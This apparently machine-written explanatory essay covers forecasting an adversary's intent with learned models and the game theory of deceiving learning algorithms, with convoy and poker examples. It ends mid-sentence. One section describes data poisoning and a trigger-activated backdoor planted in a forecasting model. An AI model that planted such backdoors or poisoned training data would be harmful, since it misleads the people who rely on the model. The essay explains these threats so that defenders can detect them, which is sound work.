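# Predicting an adversary's intent with AI, and detecting faulty or manipulated model outputs

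## What it means to predict an adversary and to check a model's output

Adversary prediction is the attempt to work out what an opponent intends and what it will do next. Military staffs and intelligence services do it before and during a conflict, and police forces, fraud investigators and network defenders do versions of it too. For most of its history, people did this work with maps and files. Software now does part of it, much of which learns from records of how opponents behaved before. Unlike the weather, an opponent has an interest in making the forecast wrong, and it can break its habits, stage false signs or tamper with the software. The two main questions are therefore how accurate these forecasts remain when an opponent wants them to fail, and how often the people who rely on them notice a bad one.

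*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) divides adversarial reasoning into recognising the opponent's intent and plan, discovering its deceptions, and forming a strategy that accounts for its countermoves.

### Capability, intent and action

In an invented example, a force called Red supplies its front line with one truck convoy every night. The convoy takes either a northern or a southern road, and a force called Blue wants to know which.

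Red's capability is what it could do. It has the trucks, and the bridges on both roads can bear them. Its intent is what the Red commander has decided or is leaning towards, and its action is what the trucks then do. These can easily differ. Red may be able to use the southern road for a whole year without ever intending to, and a commander who intends to use it tonight may find that a flood has destroyed a bridge.

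Military intelligence has long focused on what an enemy is able to do. An article in the CIA's public reading room recounts how the agency borrowed the doctrine of enemy "capabilities" from the armed forces, and rates it among the most useful things they had to offer. Capabilities are appealing because they depend largely on things that analysts can count. But when Red can use both roads, a list of its capabilities doesn't tell Blue where to put its ambush, and if Blue waits for Red to act, it will find out too late. Blue needs to know Red's intent, which is in someone's head and can change at any time.

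Kott and Ownby think it is not enough for Blue to assume that Red will do whatever serves Red best. The course of action that is theoretically best for the enemy is the most dangerous one, but culture, doctrine and psychology can make the most likely one quite different. If Red's drivers hate the southern road because of an accident two years ago, Blue might learn this from a record of past nights, but not from calculating the best route.

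### Signs that the opponent partly controls

People's thoughts show only in what they do and say, as *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper is a review of military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and New York University. Intelligence staffs call the visible signs of an adversary's thinking indicators. A US Army manual's appendix, *Indicates of Enemy Courses of Action*, warns that single indicators "cannot stand alone". The analyst has to combine them before seeing a pattern and inferring an intention from it.

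*OPSEC Indicators*, a US military text on concealing one's own plans, describes how stereotyped behaviour lets an observer anticipate what comes next. In its example, an air force always halts flying for maintenance before a burst of intensive sorties. An observer who has seen the sequence a few times can predict the sorties from the halt and guess their scale from its length. According to the text, varying the pattern makes what the observer sees more ambiguous, but a departure from the normal profile attracts analysts' attention. The text therefore also mentions "conditioning", which means getting the observer used to something before it matters.

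Red therefore controls some of the evidence Blue uses to infer Red's intent. Red's trucks need fuel, so it cannot do without tankers, but it can decide where to park them and who gets to see them. Some signs also take more resources to fake than others. For example, sending an empty convoy down the wrong road uses fuel.

### How a learned model forecasts from past cases

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting data or from practice, not from hand-written rules. Suppose Blue has recorded the signs it saw by dusk and the road Red then took on each of 100 nights. Red went north on 60 nights and south on 40. Fuel tankers were at the northern depot on 45 of the nights Red went north and 5 of the nights it went south. Red therefore went north on 45 of the 50 nights with tankers, or 90 percent. If tankers are there tonight, the model outputs "north, 90 percent". A real model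 uses many signs at once, and makes predictions for combinations missing from its data based on similar ones.

The 90 percent describes the logged nights. It is a forecast for tonight only if whatever produced those nights will also produce tonight. Probasco and colleagues suggest that software should make this clear in its wording. A display could state that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators, rather than give a 90 percent chance of an uprising, which is a prediction. The user would then have to judge whether the present case belongs with the past ones.

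Even a sound forecast of 90 percent fails one night in ten, so a single miss is little evidence against it. Some uncertainty also remains no matter how much data one collects. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. Many tosses make one very sure that the chance of heads is 50 percent, but no better at calling the next toss. Likewise, if the Red commander decides by tossing a coin each evening, a log of a thousand nights would show the odds but would not help predict the next decision.

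War is also a poor place to collect the log. CSET's account starts from a comparison with weather forecasting, which has enormous quantities of accurate measurements, taken in the same atmosphere that it tries to predict, and well-understood physics besides. It is still reliable only about a week ahead. Data on an enemy fall short of this in several ways:

- They are scarce. News reports and social media posts are plentiful, but the events to predict are not. Probasco and colleagues put the number of recorded uprisings at hundreds at most, and an adversary takes most care to hide its rarest and most valuable weapons.
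- They are skewed. One sensor may flood the system with reports from a single area. Some adversaries avoid collection better than others, so the record overstates whoever hides badly.
- Some of them are deceptive, because certain adversaries are adept at planting false evidence.

Simulated data can fill gaps where people understand the mechanics and can test the result, as they can with missiles and ships but mostly cannot with social and political decisions. *Bytes and Battles*, a paper by Afina and Grand-Clément for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, likewise notes that relevant military data is hard to find or create, and adds that it is exposed to deliberate interference.

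Probasco and colleagues conclude that where observations are too few, software is less useful than traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on a richer understanding of context. CSET repeats the point more cautiously in the summary of a later brief. The 2024 paper supports this conclusion with argument and includes no test of analysts against models on scarce data, and human analysts see the same skewed and planted evidence. The claim about what the data lack seems well founded to me, but experiments are needed to show whether analysts cope better.

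### Ordinary change and strategic deviation

Every learned model has trouble when conditions differ from those in its training data. Probasco and colleagues call this a context shift. Models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the COVID pandemic changed people's habits. A model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly on images of Germany. An adversary, unlike the shoppers of 2020, may change its behavior in order to defeat a forecast.

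Strategic deviation is changing one's behaviour because someone else is predicting it. If Red goes south because snow has closed the northern road, that is ordinary change, but if Red goes south because Blue keeps setting ambushes in the north, that is strategic deviation. Both appear in Blue's log as a run of nights when Red went south.

After the snow, Blue can log a few weeks of data, refit the model, and have one that works until the thaw. Refitting may not help for long after a strategic deviation, because Red can change its behavior again to defeat the new model. A good score on cases from before the opponent knew about the model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do once the opponent has noticed it.

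Opponents don't always deviate from their habits when it would suit them. The southern road may be longer, drivers need to learn it, and Red first has to work out that Blue is making predictions. *OPSEC Indicators* repeatedly discusses stereotyped procedures in radio messages, tests and the handling of strike forces, which suggests that forces find their habits hard to drop.

### Three routes to error

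Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, offer a notation that helps to keep the possibilities apart. "Fusion" here means combining many reports into one picture. Let S be the true state of the world. A deceiver D disguises or distorts part of it. An observer R, which may be a sensor or a soldier with a radio, reports what is left to see. A fusion system F turns the reports into an estimate S′:

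S′ = F(R(D(S)))

Some inputs to F are easier to distort than others. Kott and Milks consider maps, the position of one's own forces and one's own plan relatively immune. Sightings of the enemy, estimates of its strength and intent, and prior information about its tactics and preferences are exposed. This is a problem for a learned model because it learns from prior information about tactics.

In Kott and Milks's chain, the adversary interferes at one point, D. Using a learned model as F gives the adversary two more ways to interfere. In the convoy example, S is the whole situation at dusk, including the Red commander's decision.

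**Changed behaviour.** Red still fuels its trucks at the northern depot, because the fuel is there, but now sends them round to the southern road. D does nothing and R reports the tankers correctly. Nobody has altered F, but it still applies the old link between northern fuel and the northern road, a link that S no longer contains.

**Faked signs.** Red fuels the convoy under trees in the south and parks empty tankers at the northern depot, in plain view. D now has an effect. Suppose Red does this on every southern night and changes nothing else. Over the next 100 nights, tankers appear on 45 of the 60 northern nights and all 40 southern ones, so the true chance of "north" when Blue sees tankers is 45/85, or about 53 percent. The model still outputs 90. Blue would be closer to the true chance if it ignored the tankers and used 60 percent, the share of all nights on which Red goes north.

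**Corrupted model.** Someone working for Red gets into Blue's log and adds false records of nights when a yellow water truck stood at a crossroads and the convoy went north. This is called data poisoning. After Blue refits the model on the altered log, it works normally until Red parks a yellow truck at the crossroads, when it outputs "north" regardless of the other signs. Planted behaviour that is activated by a trigger is called a backdoor. Red could also alter the program directly. Either way, F becomes a different function.

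Faked signs and model corruption can overlap. If Red stages the same false scene for months, Blue will log it and train on it, so Red can corrupt Blue's model without breaking into any system. Kott and Ownby list a form of this risk as an open problem for software that looks for patterns in enemy movements, where the enemy might use the software to deceive its owner.

Kott and Milks argue that the error depends on D and R as much as on F, so a system has no single accuracy. They therefore object to testing whether the error stays below some limit δ often enough, that is, whether P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ, where θ is the lowest acceptable probability. The same software may pass this test against a clumsy deceiver and fail it against a skilled one. They propose instead comparing F with an accepted standard G, such as a team of human experts who receive the same reports, and measuring how often F's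 error is smaller than G's. They devised this comparison for RAID, a US research programme whose wargames set software against a human staff.

The comparison separates the quality of the software from the enemy's cunning, but if a deception fools both F and G, the software can pass even though its estimate is badly wrong. The argument also assumes that F and G arrive at similar estimates when given the same deceived reports. If S″ is the experts' estimate, the two errors can differ by at most the distance between S′ and S″, whatever D does. This assumption is reasonable for a decoy that would fool anybody, but it fails for a deception built to fool only the software, such as the yellow truck, which a human staff would ignore.

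### Wrong outputs and the people who check them

Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which give a person estimates or recommendations and leave the decision to that person. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the AI versions as systems that take in many kinds of data, generate information suited to each user and automate some of the steps that carry out a decision. US commands already use them in operations. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) notes that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover them. Much therefore depends on whether the user can recognize a bad output.

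A faulty output is a wrong output that nobody intended. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of an image classifier trained on European or winter scenes that then has to find tanks in a desert. A manipulated output is a wrong output that an adversary caused by interfering with the inputs, the training data or the model itself. The two can look identical on the screen. The system's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to whether an output is right, since classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools to detect such failures automatically are generally still missing.

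Changed behaviour fits neither label well. Red caused the error, but someone inspecting Blue's sensors, log and code would find nothing wrong. Blue could discover that the forecast was out of date only by observing the road or checking a source that the model does not use.

CSET describes a dilemma in which leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about an adversary's intentions, but relying on it adds uncertainty about the AI itself.

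People who check a model's output can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias is following wrong machine advice that one could have checked. For example, a Blue officer has a fresh photograph of trucks on the southern road but sends the ambush north because the screen shows 90 percent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a variant in which staff stop cross-checking because they believe the system has already done it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting correct machine advice, as the same officer might do the next night after the system's earlier mistake.

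Teaching officers to distrust a model can make them reject good advice as well as bad. Suppose that the model picks the right road on 90 nights in 100, and that a distrustful officer overrules it on 30 nights chosen at random. On average, the officer corrects 3 errors and rejects 27 right answers, so Blue ends up at the right road on 66 nights instead of 90. Distrust helps only if the officer directs it at the nights when the model is wrong, so a test of human checking has to mix good advice with bad and count both the errors officers accept and the right answers they reject.

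## What mathematics says about predicting an opponent who adapts

The simplest model of the convoy problem is matching pennies, a game in which two players simultaneously choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Blue is the player who wants a match, because it wants its ambush on the road that Red takes.

Suppose Blue picks the road with a deterministic program, which always gives the same answer for the same records, and Red has a copy of the program and the records. Each evening Red runs the program, and if the output is "north", Red sends the trucks south. Blue is wrong every night, and more training data would not help, because Red can do the opposite of whatever the program outputs.

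Blue can protect itself by tossing a coin to choose a road. As long as Red can't see how the coin lands before the trucks leave, Blue picks the right road half the time on average, whatever Red does. This is Blue's minimax strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. But it doesn't let Blue exploit Red's habits. If Red went north on 90 nights out of 100, Blue would still be right on only about 50 of the 100, while a program that counted Red's past choices would soon be right on about 90. Blue therefore has to balance exploiting Red's habits against protecting itself from a Red that knows its method.

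### Follow-the-leader and the deception bonus

Follow-the-leader is a learning rule that treats past behaviour as a reliable guide. In each round it picks the action that would have done best against everything the opponent has done so far. If Red has gone north on 60 nights and south on 40, Blue ambushes the northern road. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) explains that the rule is appealing when every round is an independent draw from the same odds and one action is better on average, because it then almost certainly switches actions only a finite number of times before staying with the best one.

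An opponent can exploit this rule by planning its moves. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, call the gain the deception bonus. It is the most a player could earn against a particular learner with the best sequence of moves, minus what it would earn with the best fixed, publicly known strategy. In their model, deception means building up a false expectation over time and then profiting from it, like a pool shark who plays badly until there is money on the table. Keeping an opponent guessing does not count as deception, because the fixed strategy may also be random.

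One of their games is matching pennies with an extra option for the learner. In convoy terms, Blue can ambush the northern road, ambush the southern road or stay in camp. If Blue ambushes the road Red takes, Blue gains a point and Red loses one, and if Blue picks the wrong road, the reverse happens. If Blue stays in camp, Red gets 0 and Blue gets a tiny positive amount, which could stand for the fuel it saves.

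Red can't score above 0 with a fixed public strategy. If Red announces that it will toss a fair coin every evening, an ambush earns Blue nothing on average, so Blue stays in camp to save fuel. If Red clearly favours one road, Blue ambushes that road and Red loses points.

Now suppose Blue uses follow-the-leader, and Red knows this and alternates, starting with the southern road. All options tie on the first night, so the tie-breaking rule sends Blue north.

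| Night | Red's earlier nights (north, south) | Blue's choice | Red's road | Red's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | ambush north | south | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | ambush south | north | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | stay in camp | south | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | ambush south | north | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | stay in camp | south | 0 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | ambush south | north | 1 |
| 7 | 3, 3 | stay in camp | south | 0 |
| 8 | 3, 4 | ambush south | north | 1 |
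| 9 | 4, 4 | stay in camp | south | 0 |
| 10 | 4, 5 | ambush south | north | 1 |

Red collects 6 points in ten nights, so its deception bonus is 6. Whenever Red has gone north and south equally often, either ambush would have broken even so far, and staying in camp looks slightly better to Blue. Red then goes south one night, which makes south the more frequent route, so Blue goes south the next night while Red goes north. Red earns a point every second night while this pattern continues, for a total of 501 points over 1,000 nights.

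Red used each road five times, and Blue's count of past nights was accurate. Blue lost because follow-the-leader ignores the order of events. Red alternated between the roads, so the order made the next night easy to predict. This sequence worked only because Red chose it to beat follow-the-leader, and it would fail badly against a Blue that looked for alternation.

This game shows that the bonus can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when no single round is worth much. Ahmadi and colleagues also construct games where the bonus is zero. In one, the deceiver would earn 10 points if the learner ever chose a certain action, but another action is better for the learner whatever the deceiver does. Follow-the-leader picks that better action after every possible history, so the deceiver cannot influence the learner's choice. Similarly, if Blue did best to guard its own bridge wherever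 Red's trucks went, Red could not draw Blue away by moving them.

Deception can also require long preparation. In a small game built from prime numbers, the deceiver needs 12,901 rounds to bring about the only response that benefits it.

Finding the best deception can be hard too. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard against follow-the-leader. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even getting within a fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other side's loss.

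This result doesn't protect Blue much in the convoy game, because it concerns the worst cases. The same paper gives an exact method that fills in a table whose size is roughly the number of rounds raised to the power of the number of actions the deceiver has. With two roads and 1,000 nights, the table has about a million entries, which a laptop can handle. With ten roads, it would have about 10³⁰ entries.

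Ahmadi and colleagues show how Red can do well without knowing exactly which rule Blue uses, provided it can list the candidates. Red can earn at least half of the best possible payoff, minus what it loses while learning, which becomes negligible over many rounds. Their proof assumes that Blue's rule uses only counts from a limited number of recent rounds, and that Red can clear Blue's memory of those rounds by playing a "blank" move, worth nothing to either side.

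They also measured the bonus against follow-the-leader in games with random payoffs, running 500 trials for each setting. The bonus was substantially larger in zero-sum games than in games where the players' interests partly overlapped, and it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The deceiver knew the learner's rule, and random payoffs don't model any real conflict. Still, the trials suggest that exploitable games are common and don't have to be specially constructed.

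### What a regret bound guarantees

Regret is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed rule would have done in hindsight. Suppose Blue cannot stay in camp and uses follow-the-leader, breaking ties in favour of north. If Red alternates south, north, south, north for 1,000 nights, Blue is wrong on all 1,000. The rule "always north" would have been wrong on 500, so Blue's regret is 500. De Rooij and colleagues give an almost identical example, in which the regret is about half the number of rounds.

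An algorithm called Hedge keeps regret far lower by randomising. Blue starts with a list of N forecasting rules, such as "always north" or "the same road as last night", and gives them equal weights. Each night it draws one rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. In the morning it multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is the learning rate. A small η makes the weights change slowly, while an extremely large one turns Hedge into follow-the-leader. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) includes a pencil-and-paper version in which a rule's weight doubles whenever it succeeds.

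De Rooij and colleagues go through the standard proof that Hedge's regret over T rounds is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The left-hand term is the price of not knowing at the start which rule is best, and it shrinks if the weights move quickly. The other term is the price of overreacting to recent results, and it shrinks if they move slowly. The two are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

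√((T ln N)/2)

For 1,000 nights and ten rules, η is about 0.136, so each mistake cuts a rule's weight by roughly 13 percent. Each of the two terms is about 17, so Blue should expect at most 34 more mistakes than the best of the ten rules. Over 10,000 nights the limit is about 107, or roughly one extra mistake per hundred nights. Some textbooks prove looser limits for the same algorithm. For example, the main bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) is √(2T ln N), which is twice as large and gives a limit of 68 over 1,000 nights.

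This guarantee requires no assumption about how Red chooses its roads. Red may know Hedge's code and tonight's weights, as long as it can't see tonight's random draw. If "always north" and "always south" are both on the list, one of them is wrong on at most 500 nights in 1,000. Hedge is therefore wrong on at most about 534 nights on average, while follow-the-leader could be wrong on all 1,000.

But Hedge can have low regret even when Red is unpredictable, because low regret only means that Hedge does nearly as well as the best rule on the list, and that rule may be poor. Suppose Red tosses a coin every evening to decide where to send the trucks. Each rule is then wrong on about 500 nights, and if the ten rules' guesses are unrelated, the luckiest will be wrong on perhaps 475. Hedge will be wrong on about 500, so its regret is only about 25, well within the limit, although its predictions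 are no better than chance.

The comparison in hindsight is also a little artificial when the opponent reacts. It scores each rule against the roads Red actually took, but Red chose those roads while watching Blue. If Blue had followed "always north" from the start, Red would soon have moved south, so a rule that looks good in the log would have done badly in use.

Caution also has a drawback. De Rooij and colleagues note that on easy data, where follow-the-leader settles quickly, versions of Hedge designed for the worst case typically still accumulate regret in proportion to √T. Their algorithm, FlipFlop, switches between follow-the-leader and a self-tuning form of Hedge. They prove that its regret is within a constant factor of follow-the-leader's on any sequence, and that it keeps the worst-case guarantee. Blue therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether a change in the log comes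 from snow or from a Red that has noticed the ambushes, though it still has to put a useful rule on the list.

Some low-regret learners can still be exploited. In a zero-sum game, limiting Blue's losses also limits Red's gains, so Red can't keep earning a bonus indefinitely. Most conflicts are not zero-sum, because both sides may want to save fuel or avoid a particular battle. According to Ahmadi and colleagues' summary of earlier research, Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that in some non-zero-sum games a planner earns more against certain no-regret learners than it would with any fixed public strategy. The vulnerable learners put little probability on actions with a clearly worse record. Hedge is one of them, because it gives almost no weight to a rule that has fallen far behind. Red can spend many rounds building a record that favours one response, then profit while the old record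 still outweighs the new evidence. According to the same summary, Mansour and colleagues worked out which learning rules hold the planner to what a fixed public strategy would earn, so Blue can prevent Red's extra gain by choosing one of those rules.

### When both sides try to predict each other

So far only one side has been learning, but in practice Red may be forecasting Blue's ambushes while Blue is forecasting Red's convoys. When both sides learn, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned", as the economist H. Peyton Young writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (2007). The paper surveys which learning methods lead players to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

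Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that in some games perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other at all. Their assumptions are narrower than the title suggests:

- Two players repeat a game forever, and the game is close to a zero-sum game that, like matching pennies, has only equilibria in which both players use all their actions at random.
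- Chance sets the exact payoffs once, before play starts, within a small continuous range. Each player knows only its own.
- Each player learns about the other only from the actions it can see.
- Each player is perfectly rational, and always chooses a strategy that maximises its expected payoff given its forecast.

Foster and Young don't restrict the players' initial beliefs, how they learn or how far ahead they plan. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between its forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual ones shrinks to zero. It has to forecast only the odds of each action, not which action the opponent will take. Foster and Young prove that, for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict, and that play doesn't come close to an equilibrium. The published abstract describes forecasts that are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time",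 which allows for long stretches of good ones.

To keep the argument simple, suppose the players care only about tonight. Getting through is worth 1 to Red on the northern road and 0.9 on the southern road, which is longer. An ambush on either road is worth −1. If Red thinks the chance of a northern ambush is 51 percent, going north is slightly better, so Red goes north for certain. At 52 percent, it goes south for certain. Red would toss a coin only if its forecast were exactly 20/39, or about 51.28 percent.

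If both sides forecast well and Red is certain to go north, Blue will foresee this and ambush the northern road. Red will then foresee the ambush and go south, which contradicts the assumption that it was certain to go north. The same problem arises if Red is certain to go south. Both sides can be right only if at least one of them randomises, and a perfectly rational player randomises only when its options have exactly equal expected payoffs. At any date there are only finitely many possible histories on which to base a forecast, so there are only finitely many forecasts. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts makes a player's options exactly equal is zero.

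Foster and Young credit this version to Jordan. They add a proof for players who plan ahead, a case in which patient players might in principle settle into some predictable arrangement. They first show that good forecasts would force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row. They then show that this also happens only for a set of payoffs with probability zero.

The theorem applies to the players, but not to everyone who watches them. Foster and Young point out that average behaviour may look regular from outside. When both players in matching pennies respond to each other's past frequencies, as follow-the-leader does, the long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium. An analyst who never acts on the log could report these frequencies correctly. But if Blue uses the forecast to place an ambush, Red sees the ambush and can adapt, so the forecast may no longer hold.

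Economists found more hopeful results both before and after this theorem. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. This condition is difficult to meet. If Blue believes that Red tosses a coin with some fixed but unknown bias, and Red believes the same about Blue, each responds by choosing one road for certain on almost every night. Neither is then tossing a coin, so each ruled out the other's actual strategy from the start. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005) proves a general theorem of this sort. In a large class of games, players whose beliefs are broad enough to avoid a hidden assumption of coordination cannot both learn and respond well.

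Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only the behaviour that sensible opponents would produce, not every possible behaviour. Under this weaker requirement, learning can succeed in many coordination games, where both sides gain from making the same choice, as when two drivers keep to the same side of the road. Norman finds that the problem persists in matching pennies, the game that resembles an ambush.

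Foster and Young later relaxed their assumption of perfect rationality. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player repeatedly tests a hypothesis about its opponent against recent moves and adopts a new one when it fails. The players respond almost optimally, and this small relaxation lets them learn equilibrium play. An almost rational player can randomise when its options are close but not equal in value, so the argument about exact tipping points no longer applies.

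Other papers address the grain of truth problem itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. It relies on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work and proves that players using a suitable learning method approach an approximate equilibrium, even in games whose rules they don't know at first. The 2016 paper describes its solution as "purely theoretical" but suggests that practical approximations may be possible.

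These replies show that the 2001 theorem depends on exact optimisation and on the type of game. Real commanders do not optimise exactly, so the theorem alone should not settle anything about real forecasts. But the positive results help Blue little in matching pennies. If both sides learn to play the equilibrium, Blue learns that Red is choosing as if by tossing a fair coin, and Blue's predictions are still wrong on half the nights.

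### Attackers who pose as someone else

In a security game, a defender divides its guards among several targets, and an attacker watches the schedule and then chooses where to strike. This is a Stackelberg game, meaning a game in which one side commits first. The defender's best schedule depends on what the attacker values, which the defender usually doesn't know but can infer by trying different schedules and recording where the attacker strikes. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies attackers who defeat this method by responding as a different type of attacker would.

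An example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Each night Blue can guard either a depot or a bridge. If raiders attack the depot when it is unguarded, they gain 3 and Blue loses 1. If they attack the bridge when it is unguarded, they gain 1 and Blue loses 10. If they attack a guarded target, they gain nothing and Blue loses nothing.

Honest raiders prefer to attack the depot as long as Blue guards it on fewer than three nights in four. Blue learns this and guards the depot slightly less often than that, which keeps the raiders away from the valuable bridge. The raiders gain about 0.75 from each raid, and Blue loses about 0.25.

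Now suppose that the raiders act as though the bridge were worth 9 to them. While Blue is trying out schedules, they strike the bridge whenever Blue guards the depot on more than one night in four. Blue concludes that the bridge needs most of its attention and cuts the depot's share to just under one night in four. The raiders then attack the depot and gain about 2.25 a raid, three times as much as before. They earn less while Blue is learning. When Blue splits its nights evenly, for instance, a raid on the bridge earns 0.5 and a raid on the depot would have earned 1.5, but one raid under the new schedule makes up that difference.

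Blue cannot detect the pretence from its log, because the raiders keep behaving exactly as people who valued the bridge at 9 would, and so Blue's model fits every observation. In the terms of the previous section, nobody has corrupted the program or planted a false sign, and all the raids were real.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the side that responds can always compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal for it, across several ways the other side might learn. Earlier research covered only cases where the attacker picked from a finite list of types.

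A defender can reduce the damage by planning for deception. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), the defender commits in advance to a policy that fixes its schedule for each type of attacker it might infer, and it chooses that policy knowing that the attacker will pick whichever pose benefits it most. For example, Blue could guard the depot on three nights in four whatever the raiders did, so that posing would gain them nothing. But if the bridge really were worth 9 to the raiders, they would strike it under that schedule and Blue would lose 7.5 a raid, so ignoring the evidence altogether is dangerous too. The paper's policies are a compromise between trusting the evidence and ignoring it, and in randomly generated games they gave the defender significantly better results than ignoring the possibility of manipulation did. The simulated attackers in those games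 chose their lies optimally, whereas human attackers may choose worse lies or not think of lying at all.

### Costs and limits on deviation

Most of these models describe very long games, but campaigns are short. For ten nights and ten rules, the upper bound on Hedge's regret is about 3.4 mistakes, a weak guarantee over so few nights. Short campaigns also limit a deceiver, who needs enough rounds to build a false record and enough afterwards to exploit it. One lost round can also end a war, whereas the models usually assume that play continues after a loss.

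The opponents in these models can also switch actions freely unless the payoffs include a penalty for switching. For a real convoy, changing roads requires fuel and driver training, and terrain or doctrine may rule it out altogether.

The result of the convoy game changes a good deal if one road is worse for Red than the other. Suppose Red gets 1 if its convoy gets through and 0 if Blue intercepts it, and taking the southern road lowers Red's payoff by c in both cases. Blue announces that it will ambush the northern road with probability p and the southern road otherwise. Red then earns 1 − p on average by going north and p − c by going south, so it goes north as long as p is below (1 + c)/2.

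If c is 0, Blue can raise p only to 50 percent before Red leaves the northern road, as in ordinary matching pennies. If c is 0.6, Blue can ambush the northern road on just under 80 percent of nights, tell Red so, and still find the trucks there. If c is above 1, Blue can wait in the north every night and Red will keep coming. Red is fully rational and knows Blue's plan in all three cases, but it becomes predictable because deviating would leave it worse off than accepting the ambushes.

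But Blue has to know c. If Blue sets its schedule for c = 0.6 but the real value is 0.2, Red takes the southern road and Blue catches it on only about 20 nights in 100. Estimating c means surveying roads, counting tankers and working out what the drivers can do, which is the traditional study of enemy capabilities. Red can try to distort the estimate, for instance by quietly repairing the southern road or leaving broken trucks beside it for Blue to photograph.

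## Game-playing programs against opponents who change their play

In the early 1950s, two researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories built machines that played matching pennies against people. D. W. Hagelbarger built the first from relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges. His paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), explains that a telephone company could use machines that adjust themselves because it serves large numbers of people whose needs change. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simplified version and described it in a 1953 memo.

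Shannon believed that people are bad at behaving randomly, according to Bailey in *Shannon's Mind Reading Machine*, and his machine looked for habits in their play. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the rule from the memo. The machine distinguishes eight situations, according to whether the player won or lost the round before last, then kept or changed their choice, and then won or lost the last round. For each situation, it records what the player did next. For example, a player who loses, switches and loses again may usually switch back. Once the player has done the same thing twice in a situation, the machine predicts that they will do it again. Until then, it moves at random.

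Hagelbarger's machine is usually reported to have won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or about 53 percent. That edge is small, but over so many rounds it is far larger than luck would explain. Shannon's design was better, as a 2020 software reconstruction of both machines confirmed.

A player who tosses a coin breaks even with either machine, but one who knows Shannon's rule can do much better. In each situation, the player does the same thing twice, so that the machine predicts a third time, and then does the opposite and wins. The machine now has only one example of the new behaviour, so it moves at random on the next visit to that situation. If the player repeats the new behaviour on that visit, winning half the time, the machine then predicts it and the player can switch again. The player wins every second visit and half of the others, or 75 percent overall. Few visitors to a laboratory would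 manage this, because it requires keeping eight tallies in their head.

The memo's opening, reproduced in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, mentions two approaches to the game. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed it mathematically and concluded that a player should choose by tossing a coin. Edgar Allan Poe treated it as psychology in "The Purloined Letter", where a schoolboy wins a guessing game by judging how clever each opponent is. Shannon wrote that his machine was closer to Poe's method. Designers of poker programs later faced the same choice between mathematics and psychology, with much more at stake in each round.

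### Safe play and exploitative play in poker

A near-minimax poker program plays the same strategy whoever its opponent is. Programmers often build one with counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself many times and keeps a running total of regret for every action at every decision. In a two-player zero-sum game, this leads towards an equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain why the result is only approximate in full-sized poker. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programmers group similar hands and bets, solve the smaller game and translate the solution back to the full one. Libratus, a program that used this approach, defeated top professionals.

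A near-minimax strategy wins less than it could against a weak player. If a poker opponent folds too often, bluffing constantly is profitable, but an equilibrium strategy doesn't do this because constant bluffing would lose to someone who calls. A program with an opponent model estimates how its opponent chooses actions and plays the best response to that estimate.

A best response is usually easy to exploit, so a program that plays one can suffer large losses if its model of the opponent is wrong. An opponent can also cause the error on purpose. It might fold for an hour while the pots are small, wait for the program to start bluffing, and then call when the pot is large. This would earn it the deception bonus described in the previous section. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* says that existing exploitation methods are often vulnerable to both modelling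 errors and deceptive adversaries.

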